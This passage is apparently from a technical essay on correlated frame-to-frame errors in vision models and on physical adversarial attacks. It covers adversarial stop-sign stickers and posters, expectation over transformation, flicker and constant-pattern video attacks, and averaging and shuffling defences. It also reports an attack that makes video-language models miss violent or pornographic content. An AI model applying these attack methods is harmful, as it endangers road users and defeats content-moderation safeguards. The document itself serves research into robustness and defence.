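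Several checks suggest that the models, not the data, caused most of this loss. Without the annotators' review, the best classifier's loss would have been only about two points larger. The loss was between 13 and 17 points at each of the three most common frame rates. Shankar and colleagues also removed one type of compressed frame at a time, in case compression had damaged some images. The loss never fell below 10 points. It shrank when they removed the types that reuse content from other frames, so compression may explain a small part.

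Earlier studies had found less. According to Shankar and colleagues, two of them offered only anecdotes from a few videos, and a third, by Gu and colleagues, reported a drop of about 3% for the best classifiers. Their test was less strict. For each frame that a classifier got right, Gu and colleagues checked one other frame at a fixed distance in time, whereas under worst-frame accuracy an error on any of about 20 frames counts as a failure.

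### The same numbers as a measure of correlation

Shankar and colleagues rightly present their results as evidence that models are fragile, and worst-frame accuracy also shows how far errors cluster. If the standard network's errors were independent, it would be right on all 20 frames of a set with probability 0.675²⁰, or 0.04%. It was actually right on all 20 in 52.5% of sets.

The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures and are not results from the paper. They assume 20 frames per set and the same accuracy on the neighbours as on the anchor. Assuming equal accuracy is reasonable because the anchor was chosen at random. The 2021 version of the paper added CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, to the comparison.

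| Classifier and videos | Right on the anchor | Right on every frame | Right on every frame if errors were independent | Average share of wrong frames in sets with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% | 0.04% | 68% |
| Larger network with video training, ImageNet-Vid | 84.8% | 70.2% | 4% | 51% |
| Larger network with video training, YouTube-BB | 92.9% | 84.7% | 23% | 46% |
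| CLIP, ImageNet-Vid | 95.3% | 89.2% | 38% | 44% |

The last column is the per-frame error rate divided by the share of sets that contain an error. For the standard network, that is 32.5% divided by 47.5%. In sets where this network made an error, it was wrong on about two out of three frames on average.

These figures also set a minimum for the error correlation. The standard network gets no frames wrong in 52.5% of its sets and an average of 68% wrong in the others. That difference alone requires an average correlation of at least 0.5 between errors on frames in the same set. For the other three rows, the minimum is about 0.4. Twenty frames are therefore worth at most about two independent ones.

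This pattern arises because some videos are harder than others, just as it arose from the one bad encounter in eight in the earlier example. A dog in clear view is easy to recognise throughout a video, while a squirrel half hidden by leaves is hard in every frame. Some frames are also hard for many models at once. Shankar and colleagues picked the neighbouring frame in each set that the most classifiers got wrong, then tested all the classifiers on those frames. Accuracy again fell substantially, though less than when each classifier was tested on its own worst frame from each set.

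The published figures for the standard network limit how well a majority vote could do. The network gets 32.5% of all frames wrong, but these errors occur in only 47.5% of sets. If exactly half the frames in each of those sets were wrong, errors would make up only 23.75% of all frames. The remaining 8.75% must come from sets in which most frames are wrong, and each such set can add at most another half of its frames. A majority vote would therefore fail in at least 17.5% of sets, compared with about 3% if errors were independent.

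Voting can still correct some of the errors that flicker between frames. In at least 15% of sets, the standard network was right on the anchor and wrong on some other frame, and a vote corrects those errors when the right frames outnumber the wrong ones. For the larger network on ImageNet-Vid, the same calculation shows that a vote is certain to fail in only 0.6% of sets, so we can't tell from the published accuracies whether voting would do very well or hardly better than a single frame.

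### Newer models

CLIP's loss of 6.1 points is less than half that of the older networks, so better models flicker less on these videos. There is less evidence on current detectors, partly because most benchmarks for the widely used YOLO family still evaluate single images (*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, 2025).

Mishra and colleagues tested traffic sign recognisers on 50,732 consecutive video frames, mostly filmed at night. Three recent recognisers scored between 90% and 94.5% mean average precision on selected stills, but between 60.5% and 70.5% on video. Most of the video came from the same recordings as the stills, but the people who chose the stills had left out frames with severe glare or motion blur. Harder frames therefore account for part of the drop, whether or not the output flickers from frame to frame.

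Mishra and colleagues' own system gives a better idea of how many of these errors can be corrected. It classifies signs on every third frame, takes the most common label among the last five classifications, and keeps that label until strong evidence contradicts it. This raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. About a quarter of the signs in individual frames were still missed or mislabelled, probably in part because some errors outlast the window of roughly half a second. With the same method, another recogniser's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67%. It also detected fewer signs, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a filtering rule that relabelled some of its boxes and a tracker that discarded others.

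Labels also flicker in models that label every pixel. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that between 15.7% and 29.5% of pixels in drone video changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. Camera motion explains some of this, since the same pixel may show a different spot on the ground in the next frame. After the researchers corrected for the motion in one method's output, the share of pixels that changed label, averaged over five scenes, fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%.

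Output that stays stable across frames can still be wrong. Mishra and colleagues define consistency as the share of consecutive frames in which a sign keeps its label, and they point out that a system that gives a sign the same wrong label in every frame scores 100%. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) gives the same warning about models that map the occupied space around a car. The paper's consistency scores improve with any procedure that makes the output change less, even if it reduces accuracy.

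This is a practical problem when software uses persistence to judge its own detections. *PTC-IoU* (2026) estimates detection quality partly from how much confidence carries over between neighbouring frames. If two cars have a combined confidence of 1.7 and only one reappears, with a confidence of 0.7, this part of the estimate is 0.7 / (1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7), or 0.41. By the same formula, a phantom that stayed in the same place with the same confidence would score the maximum of 1.

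Two studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, examine related weaknesses. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after a shift in which video frames it receives, but cautions that even a stable answer may ignore decisive evidence. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two consecutive frames and asked models to detect the anomaly. The models generally performed near chance in the main test, although they consistently detected a frame of pure noise. Neither result measures how errors correlate across frames, but a model that barely registers the order of its frames probably gains little from the small changes between them.

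### Modelling errors that persist

The simplest model of persistent misses has two states, detected and missed. Let a be the probability that the detector loses a detected object in the next frame, and b the probability that it finds a missed one again. Then

share of frames missed = a / (a + b)

average length of a run of misses = 1 / b

error correlation between frames k apart = (1 − a − b)ᵏ

The last line is the decaying correlation used earlier to calculate the effective number of frames, with r = 1 − a − b.

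Two detectors can miss an object equally often but lose it for very different lengths of time. Suppose both miss 10% of frames. If errors are independent, the chance of a miss after a detection (a) is 0.1, the chance of a detection after a miss (b) is 0.9, and a run of misses lasts 1.1 frames on average. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9, a is 0.01, b is 0.09, and the average run lasts 11 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row and five more lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, the detector with correlated errors would produce a run of at least 14 misses about every 13 seconds on average, while the one with independent errors would take more than 100,000 years.

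Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to driving data. They replayed 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with human annotations. They estimated separate transition probabilities for every combination of direction, distance and visibility, so their model includes both persistence within a condition and differences between conditions. Because the annotations came only twice a second, the fitted probabilities describe changes over half a second, not from frame to frame. Piazzoni and colleagues also note that most earlier error models relied on private data, which makes direct comparison impossible.

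They recommend looking at both the detection rate and the longest interval without a detection. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a precursor to their study, varied the average duration of misses in simulation, up to ten seconds. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car whose perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames at 30 frames a second. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs, after the vehicle reappeared and the controller treated it as new.

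Many errors matter much less than that. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scored phantom detections by how much speed a car would lose by reacting to them, and missed objects by how hard it would have to brake or steer to avoid them. In two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds for a critical error.

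Standard probabilistic trackers assume that detection errors are independent over time. Motro and Ghosh call this assumption unrealistic because "detections at nearby timesteps are highly correlated". They reason that a detector should repeat its mistakes when its inputs are very similar, so they built this persistence into a tracker.

They illustrate the difference with the black car that their detector lost for three scans. Suppose the tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence beforehand, and its model assumes that the detector misses 5% of the time. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or about 0.01%, and the probability that the car exists falls to 11%. If misses tend to persist, three in a row are much more likely. In a simple version of their model, the first miss has a probability of 2.5% and each further one 52.5%, so three in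 a row have a probability of 0.7%, and the probability that the car exists falls only to about 87%.

Assuming independence also makes a tracker overconfident in false detections. In another example, the detector reports a car four times where there is only a cluster of objects, including a bicycle and a signpost. Each detection has a 15% chance of being real. Under Motro and Ghosh's assumptions, a tracker that treats the four detections as independent evidence would calculate a 99.8% probability that a car is there.

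Motro and Ghosh tested the tracker on ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles. Allowing for persistent false detections raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points. They suggest that few unexpected misses remained with the strong detector because the tracker already accounted for hidden objects and could safely use low-confidence detections.

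The tracker distinguishes real cars from false detections by assuming that false detections rarely move and rarely persist when the viewing angle changes. The second assumption is plausible for a bicycle that happens to line up with a signpost, but not for a poster designed to fool the detector from many angles.

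## One altered object, many views

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign at many sizes. Lu and colleagues argued that, because of this change in scale, an attack works only at certain distances. From far away, a camera blurs a fine pattern into the surrounding colour. From close up, the pattern covers many more pixels than in the image the attacker computed it for. They added that if attacks are weaker at a distance, the first readings will mostly be correct, and a rolling majority vote will already hold many of them when the car reaches the range where the attack works.

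To test this, they took 100 photographs of stop signs and computed three perturbations of each against YOLO, a standard detector. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a full-size sign 76 centimetres wide. Some alterations made the detector miss a sign it had recognised when clean. Their main measure, the destruction rate, was the share of these signs that the detector recognised again in a photograph of the print.

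The destruction rate rose from 32% at half a metre to 86% at 1.5 metres for an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step many times, and from 51% to 93% for a slower search that makes smaller changes. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 27% of the signs altered by the first attack and 28% of the clean ones.

That baseline was weak, however. After Lu and colleagues cropped the original photographs to the sign, the detector found it in only 11% of them, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. The destruction rate partly corrects for this by counting only signs that the detector recognised before the attack, but this leaves a small sample.

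The attacks were also weaker than they looked. Lu and colleagues allowed large changes, up to 51 of 255 brightness levels in two of the three attacks, but they computed each perturbation for a single image. They acknowledged that their method also wasted effort on changing parts of the detector's output unrelated to the stop sign. The experiment is good evidence that a perturbation made for one view rarely works in others by luck, but it didn't test perturbations designed to work in all of them. Lu and colleagues asked, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" They thought that if the answer was no, adversarial examples might be a curiosity of little practical importance.

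### Choosing one pattern for all the views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that the answer was yes, at least for image classifiers. Their method is called expectation over transformation. The attacker first describes the conditions under which a camera might see the object, such as distances, angles and lighting, then searches for one perturbation with the lowest average loss over all of them:

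minimise over δ: E[ L( t(x + δ) ) ], averaged over transformations t drawn from T

Here x is the object's appearance and δ is the change to it. Each transformation t turns the altered appearance into the image a camera would record from one view, and T is the distribution of views. L is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Athalye and colleagues also add a penalty for visible changes. A perturbation that works perfectly in one view and fails in the rest has a high average loss, so the search tends to find perturbations that work reasonably well in most views.

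This undermines the argument that voting across frames offers protection. A long vote fails when the error rate within the encounter is above one half. If T resembles the views a car gets as it approaches, the average loss is a smooth proxy for that error rate, so the attacker is optimising almost exactly the quantity that decides the vote.

Suppose a majority vote draws equally on far, middle and near frames. A pattern that fools the model on 90% of near frames and 10% of the others fools it on 37% of all frames, so a vote over many frames is right. A pattern that fools it on 65% of frames at every distance is less effective up close, but it makes that vote wrong. Lu and colleagues relied on views differing too much to fail together, but an attacker can use expectation over transformation to find a pattern that makes them do so.

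Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random changes of scale, rotation, position, brightness and noise. A classifier labelled the original images correctly 70% of the time. With the adversarial perturbations added, it was correct 0.9% of the time and gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle and baseball with altered surfaces, each photographed 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. A majority vote over either set would have returned the attacker's label. When the classifier didn't label the turtle a rifle, it often chose something similar, such as "revolver" or "holster", which suggests that the pattern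 imitated features of a gun rather than only adding noise.

Distance varied much less than angle in these tests. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues optimised over camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. A stop sign's width in the image grows by a factor of about 1.8 over the stretch of road where a car has to decide whether to brake. The turtle is therefore strong evidence that changing angles and light do not protect a classifier, but weak evidence about changing distance, which was the basis for most of Lu and colleagues' argument.

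### The drive-by test and the objection to it

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a much wider range of distances. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also averages the loss over many views. It uses both simulated changes and photographs of real signs at various distances and angles, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. It confines the perturbation to the sign's surface, and the attacker can shape the perturbation to look like graffiti. Because Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to vote over several frames, they required the attack to work across a range of distances and angles.

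The researchers drove towards a stop sign on a straight road with a smartphone mounted on the car. Recording began about 76 metres away and continued until the car had passed the sign, at speeds of up to 32 km/h. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame by hand and gave the cropped images to a classifier. They sampled frames because a car would probably skip some to save computing time and take a majority vote over the rest.

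The classifier recognised the unaltered sign in every sampled frame. With an altered poster covering the sign, the classifier classified it as "speed limit 45" in 100% of frames, and with black and white stickers, in 84.8%. Stickers made for a second classifier worked against that classifier in 87.5% of frames. Sampling every fifteenth frame did not significantly change the results.

At 32 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car travels about 3 metres between sampled frames. These frames were far less alike than neighbouring video frames, yet they produced the same error because they all showed the altered sign.

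Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a car does not find signs this way. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from the drive-by tests, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's group argued that cropping tightly around the sign and resizing the result to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box, and it does so imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place within the box each time.

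Cropping made some difference. When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the images more randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. But the classifiers still mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, so careful cropping was not the main reason the attack worked.

Another likely explanation for the detectors' success is that Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the signs against two small classifiers, not YOLO or Faster R-CNN. When a pattern fails against a model it wasn't made for, we learn little about whether motion would defeat a pattern made for that model.

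In the same exchange, Lu and colleagues considered why one pattern might fool a network across two viewing angles and a range of scales. One possibility was that networks learn this consistency from seeing objects from many sides in training. They thought it would take compelling evidence to believe this, and preferred to blame the cropping. If the training explanation is right, though, correlated errors are partly a side effect of good training, because a network that has learned to recognize a stop sign from every distance may also give an altered sign the same wrong label from every distance.

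### Patterns that fool detectors

Two months later, three of the same researchers produced physical signs that fooled a detector (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They searched for patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign. They made three such patterns and inserted them digitally into videos, including some not used in the search. The detector found the original signs in all 260 frames but the altered signs in only 12.

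They then printed the patterns, attached them to a real sign and drove past. The two milder patterns had no clear effect. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 65% and 43% of frames with these patterns, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary, smaller sign nearby. With the third, far more extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The table adds up the published counts for this third pattern over far, medium and near frames.

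| Background and version of the pattern | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, darker print | 12 of 42 frames | 42 of 42 frames |
| Trees, brighter print | 1 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Sky, darker print | 43 of 67 | 60 of 67 |
| Sky, brighter print | 22 of 65 | 20 of 61 |

In front of trees, a majority vote over all these frames would have missed the altered sign and found the ordinary one. In front of the sky, the vote would have found the darker print of the altered sign and missed the brighter one. It would also have missed the ordinary sign there, so the attack explains little of that miss. The background is a common cause that changes the detection result in most frames of an encounter.

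These counts also contradict the earlier point about timing. When the altered sign was against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected it in 48 of 51 near frames but only 17 of 81 frames from farther away. Its errors came early, so a rolling vote would have started with many wrong readings, and the correct ones might have come too late for the car to stop.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to detectors by also varying the sign's size and position within the image. In outdoor video, YOLO v2 missed a stop sign in 72.5% of frames when their poster covered it and in 63.5% when it had their stickers on it. If the frames were otherwise independent, a majority vote over 31 of them would miss the sign more than 99% of the time with the poster and about 94% with the stickers.

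They also tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, although they had designed it for a different model. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 40.2% of outdoor frames. Under the same assumption of independent errors, a 31-frame vote would reduce that to about 13%, so voting can help when an attacker has optimised against the wrong model. It would probably help less if errors were correlated across frames.

Eykholt and colleagues report success at distances of up to 9 metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to start braking before it reached the range they tested. They left attacks on moving vehicles to future work.

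### What it costs to cover more views

The more views a perturbation has to cover, the larger it generally has to be. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern needs less change to survive rotation alone than to survive rescaling and shifts of position as well. In their simulations, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times greater for 3D objects seen from all sides than for flat images.

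OpenAI's altered pictures of a cat show the same tradeoff. Lu and colleagues judged that most people would not notice the changes in a version that fooled a classifier at several scales, but they thought the tampering was obvious in a version that also worked at several orientations.

The changes to traffic signs are usually conspicuous. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, says this is because a camera has to be able to register the perturbation and because any addition stands out on a sign's plain, uniform surface. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, describes its altered stop signs as "overt". People would probably notice the changes, but would still recognise a stop sign.

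*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises the stop sign attack on the grounds that anyone who wants to disable a sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes much less expertise. Self-driving cars also have to cope with missing signs because some blow over in the wind. This is a good argument against treating adversarial stickers as a uniquely serious threat to road safety, but it doesn't support voting, because a bag also hides the sign in every frame. Whether people can see the alteration affects how long it stays in place and whether a driver intervenes, but it doesn't change the result of voting across frames.

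Large patterns can also survive a simple defence that defeats tiny perturbations. Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of images and then restored their original size, which wipes out fine detail. This restored detection in all ten images with perturbations made for a single view, but with the three patterns made for many views, the detector found the sign in only 27 of 260 frames. They suggested that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which are easy to disrupt, while large ones work as patterns that the network recognises.

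In the same study, limiting the pattern to a small part of the sign made the attack much harder. Small patches fooled the detector only occasionally, and mostly on distant signs. Stickers later fooled YOLO v2, which shows that this limit was not fixed, although those stickers were two broad bars across the sign.

### The views that remain

Expectation over transformation doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on views outside the distribution the attacker chose. That distribution also has to resemble real conditions, though a crude approximation of lighting, camera noise and printing errors was enough for Athalye and colleagues. A mismatch weakened the attack by Lu, Sibai and Fabry. With the first of their three patterns, the detector found the sign in 1 of 110 digitally altered frames, but in 65% of frames once they had printed the pattern and put it on a real sign. They suspected that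 the camera, printing, viewing conditions and lighting caused the difference.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how a printed patch's success depends on the camera's position. They optimised each patch from a single starting view, using simulated transformations. They then attached the patches to seven objects, including three traffic signs, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The table shows how often a current type of classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

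| Distance | Up to 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The patch succeeded in 45% of all photographs, but that average depends on where the camera was. The attacker's label would win a majority vote if every photograph were taken nearly head-on from within 3 metres, but not if they were all taken from farther away. In that case, another wrong label might still win.

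Yuan and Zhang also tested the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into a photograph. For close views from more than 45° to the side, it predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was almost zero. Beyond 3 metres, it predicted 8% to 14%, but the real rates were 20% to 25%. An attacker who optimises with such a simulation may waste effort on views where the patch almost never works, and a defender who tests with it may underestimate the risk at a distance.

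Their larger study used 3D reconstructions of 87 real scenes, 28 of them from driving data. Attacks that succeeded in the starting view often failed outside a narrow range of viewing positions. Optimising over transformations consistent with the scene's geometry widened that range.

Other recent work also finds that distance weakens printed patterns more reliably than angle. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that attacks using altered traffic signs had similar success from different angles but succeeded less from farther away, and attributes part of the decline to its small A4 prints. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that a patch worn by a person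 worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, with acceptable results from 30° to either side. The patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also lost effect with distance, but the detector found fewer people at long range even without a patch.

Attackers' models of viewing conditions are becoming more realistic. *R-PGA* (2026), for example, designs camouflage with 3D reconstructions in which the lighting can change. The claim that motion alone defeats physical attacks no longer holds, but the narrower claim that each pattern works only over a limited range of views has held up well. Most distances in these recent tests are too short to show whether that range would include the stretch from 25 to 14 metres from the sign, where a car at 50 km/h has to decide. A larger pattern can work from farther away. A majority vote can recover the sign only if more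 than half of the frames from that stretch show views in which the pattern does not work.

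## What averaging over frames removes and what it leaves

A majority vote combines outputs after the model has processed each frame. A system can also average the images first and run the model once on the result. Suppose n frames show the same scene and line up exactly, pixel by pixel. Each frame is then

xᵢ = s + δᵢ

Here s is the scene and δᵢ is the perturbation in frame i. The average of the frames is

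average = s + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Averaging n frames leaves the scene s unchanged. If the perturbations in different frames are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their sum has variance nσ², so their average has standard deviation σ/√n. If every frame contains the same perturbation δ, the averaged frame is s + δ, and averaging removes none of the perturbation. Between these extremes, the earlier formula for correlated averages applies, with the correlation between perturbations in place of the correlation between errors.

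| Correlation between perturbations | Size left after averaging 5 frames | Size left after averaging 30 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 45% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 72% |
| 1 (constant) | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255, up or down at random in each frame. Averaging 5 frames reduces the typical shift to 3.6 levels, and averaging 30 reduces it to 1.5. If each pixel shifts the same way in every frame, averaging leaves the full shift of 8 levels.

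These figures treat the perturbation as noise, but an attacker chooses it to do harm. If a model's stop-sign score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the most damaging perturbation depends only on the weights, so it is the same in every frame. For this model, averaging wouldn't help even if the attacker used different perturbations. If each one lowers its own frame's score by 6 points, the average image also scores 6 points lower.

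Averaging can weaken such an attack only because real networks are not linear. The most damaging change differs from one image to the next, so perturbations computed separately for each frame partly cancel.

Averaging pixels can give a different result from averaging scores. Suppose 30 frames each contain a different perturbation that cuts a sign's score from 0.9 to 0.1. The average of the scores is 0.1, and the system misses the sign. Averaging the images first might remove enough of the perturbations to bring the score back to 0.9. Averaging images can also lower the score when clean frames don't line up. Each frame might score 0.9, but their blurred average might score 0.3.

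### Lining up the frames

Averaging pixels across frames from a moving car blurs the image. The 75-centimetre stop sign from the earlier example is 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the camera's path. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its image is 30 pixels wide and 120 pixels from the centre of the picture. At 50 km/h, the sign drifts outwards by about 10 pixels over five frames, a third of its initial width. Over 30 frames, it drifts 139 pixels and more than doubles in size. Averaging the raw frames would smear the lettering after five frames and leave almost nothing recognisable after 30.

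The software therefore has to shift and rescale each frame until the sign lines up in all of them, and any misalignment blurs the sign again.

Alignment also changes which perturbations stay constant across frames. If an attacker adds a pattern to the same pixels of every frame while the sign moves, aligning the frames on the sign makes the pattern slide across it, and averaging weakens any detail finer than the distance it slides. A sticker on the sign moves and grows with it, so aligning the sign more accurately also aligns the sticker more accurately, and more of the sticker survives averaging.

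### Perturbations that change from frame to frame

Much of the evidence on changing and constant perturbations comes from action recognisers, networks that label what a person in a short clip is doing. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether a perturbation still works when the order of the frames changes. They used 1,900 videos that four recognisers all labelled correctly. They attacked the videos with 30 steps of the fast gradient sign method, which gave each frame its own perturbation of at most 4 brightness levels. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 0.3% and 8.3%. When they shuffled the attacked frames, three of the four recognisers were right more than half the time.

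Reordering the frames does little harm to clean videos, because the recognisers rely mostly on objects and backgrounds. When Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of each clean video with a copy of a single frame, the recognisers still labelled 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. When they did the same with attacked videos, repeating one perturbed frame throughout the clip, accuracy was between 46% and 61%, so most of the attack's effect had gone.

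A repeated pattern is therefore effective only if the attacker optimises it for repetition. Hwang and colleagues also searched for the single pattern that did the most damage when added to every frame. The table shows each recogniser's accuracy under both attacks, and its accuracy when they defended it against the first.

| Recogniser | Separate perturbation for each frame | Same pattern in every frame | Separate perturbations, with shuffling defence |
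|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 17.9% | 94.1% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 27.5% | 89.1% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 26.6% | 70.3% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 8.3% | 37.6% |

The defence randomly replaces short runs of frames with nearby runs, does this ten times, and combines the ten outputs. It lowers accuracy on clean videos by 2 to 12 percentage points.

Shuffling worked worst on X3D, which was also the recogniser most vulnerable to a constant pattern. Hwang and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one frame of an X3D clip often works in neighbouring frames too. If so, shuffling the frames does little to disrupt the attack, and an attacker loses little by using the same pattern in every frame.

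Hwang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the shuffling and used expectation over transformation to optimise over random frame orders. The defended recognisers did better against this attacker than against the one who ignored the defence, with 97.6% accuracy on I3D and 52.2% on X3D. They suggest that there are too many possible orders for the attacker to cover. But extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the search was probably poor. An attacker who adds the same pattern to every frame doesn't need this search, because shuffling leaves the pattern unchanged, but the paper's comparison of defences doesn't include such an attack.

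### The same pattern in every frame

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran that missing test in *FeatureFool*. They take any video, find the frame with the most motion, and compute a map of the pixels that most influence a recogniser's output. They then scale the map down and add it to every frame of the video they want the target model to misread, without having to query that model.

The test used 100 videos from each of three datasets. Without a defence, two recognisers mislabelled 70% to 74% of the videos. They mislabelled 62% to 66% after shuffling, and 64% to 68% with a different defence, which adds a learned pattern intended to push a video back towards its correct label. By comparison, an attack that lays translucent comments over the video succeeded 70% to 76% of the time without a defence and 46% to 52% of the time after shuffling.

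Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to their pattern remaining in each frame regardless of order. That is plausible, but the pattern's strength may also contribute. The image quality they report implies a typical change of 8 to 9 brightness levels, at least twice the maximum that Hwang and colleagues allowed. Their count also includes any videos the recogniser would have mislabelled after shuffling alone, although these should be a small share.

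A constant pattern also defeats systems that look at only some of the frames. Tang and colleagues relied on this to attack VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, which answer questions about a video from a few sampled frames. VideoLLaMA2 failed to identify violence, crime or pornography in 76% of the altered clips, and ShareGPT4Video in 71%. Under the weakest rival attack, they missed only 11% and 13%, so the clips themselves were not hard to judge.

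### Attacks that work at any moment

Attackers of live video have a separate reason to prefer constant patterns. A live recogniser cuts the stream into clips, and an attacker who has intercepted the stream doesn't know where each clip begins. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, found that the perturbation computed for a frame depends heavily on the frame's position in the clip. In a 16-frame clip, the perturbations for the same frame at the fifth and ninth positions had a correlation of only 0.39, and no two positions had a correlation above 0.47.

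They then trained a 16-frame perturbation to make a recogniser mislabel clips of people applying lipstick without changing its labels for 100 other actions. It worked on 84% of lipstick clips when it started at the same moment as the clip, but on an average of only 68% across all possible offsets. They trained another version to work at every offset. Its average success was 84%, and its 16 frames looked much alike.

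This led them to try repeating a single pattern in every frame, which worked about as well. The share of lipstick clips it disguised and the share of other clips it left correctly labelled were both between 83% and 88%. So an attacker who prepares for unknown timing may produce a perturbation that averaging doesn't remove, even without planning for averaging.

Using the same pattern on every frame weakens an attack more when the recogniser depends on motion. On a dataset of hand gestures, a constant pattern disguised "sliding hand right" in 84.6% of clips, almost as many as the 85.1% for a changing pattern. For "shaking hand", whose movement is unlike that of any other gesture in the dataset, the figures were 70.9% and 79%. A stop sign looks the same in every frame, so an attack on a sign detector probably loses little effectiveness by keeping the pattern constant.

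However, a perturbation can work at any moment without being constant. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) tinted each frame with one uniform colour that changed from frame to frame. For a 90-frame clip, the attack consists of 270 numbers, one for each colour channel of each frame. A single sequence of tints fooled the I3D recogniser on 93% of test videos. A version trained to start at any point in the clip still fooled it on 83%.

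When Pony and colleagues shuffled the order of the colours in the first sequence, its success rate dropped from 93% to 42%. Averaging over a full cycle would turn the flicker into a steady tint, so a long average should weaken this attack far more than it weakens a sticker attack. Hwang and colleagues' shuffling defence also worked against flickering, raising I3D's accuracy from 29% to 83%.

Pony and colleagues then played such sequences through a colour-changing light bulb in a room with a camera. In one example, the recogniser labelled a person ironing as drawing. These demonstrations on individual videos show that the attack can work physically, but not how often. An ordinary bulb can't change colour instantly, so they had to use smoother sequences. Averaging over a few frames removes less of a smoother flicker, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same tint.

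The demonstration also shows a drawback of combining many frames. The recogniser's 90-frame buffer made it slow to react to the attack, but also slow to recover once the attack stopped.

### Measuring how much survives a filter

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested averaging as an attack rather than a defence in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*. People who post videos of themselves can add faint perturbations to stop others from using the videos to generate fakes. Someone making fakes may average neighbouring frames to remove the perturbations. The mathematics is the same as for a car that averages frames to remove an attack.

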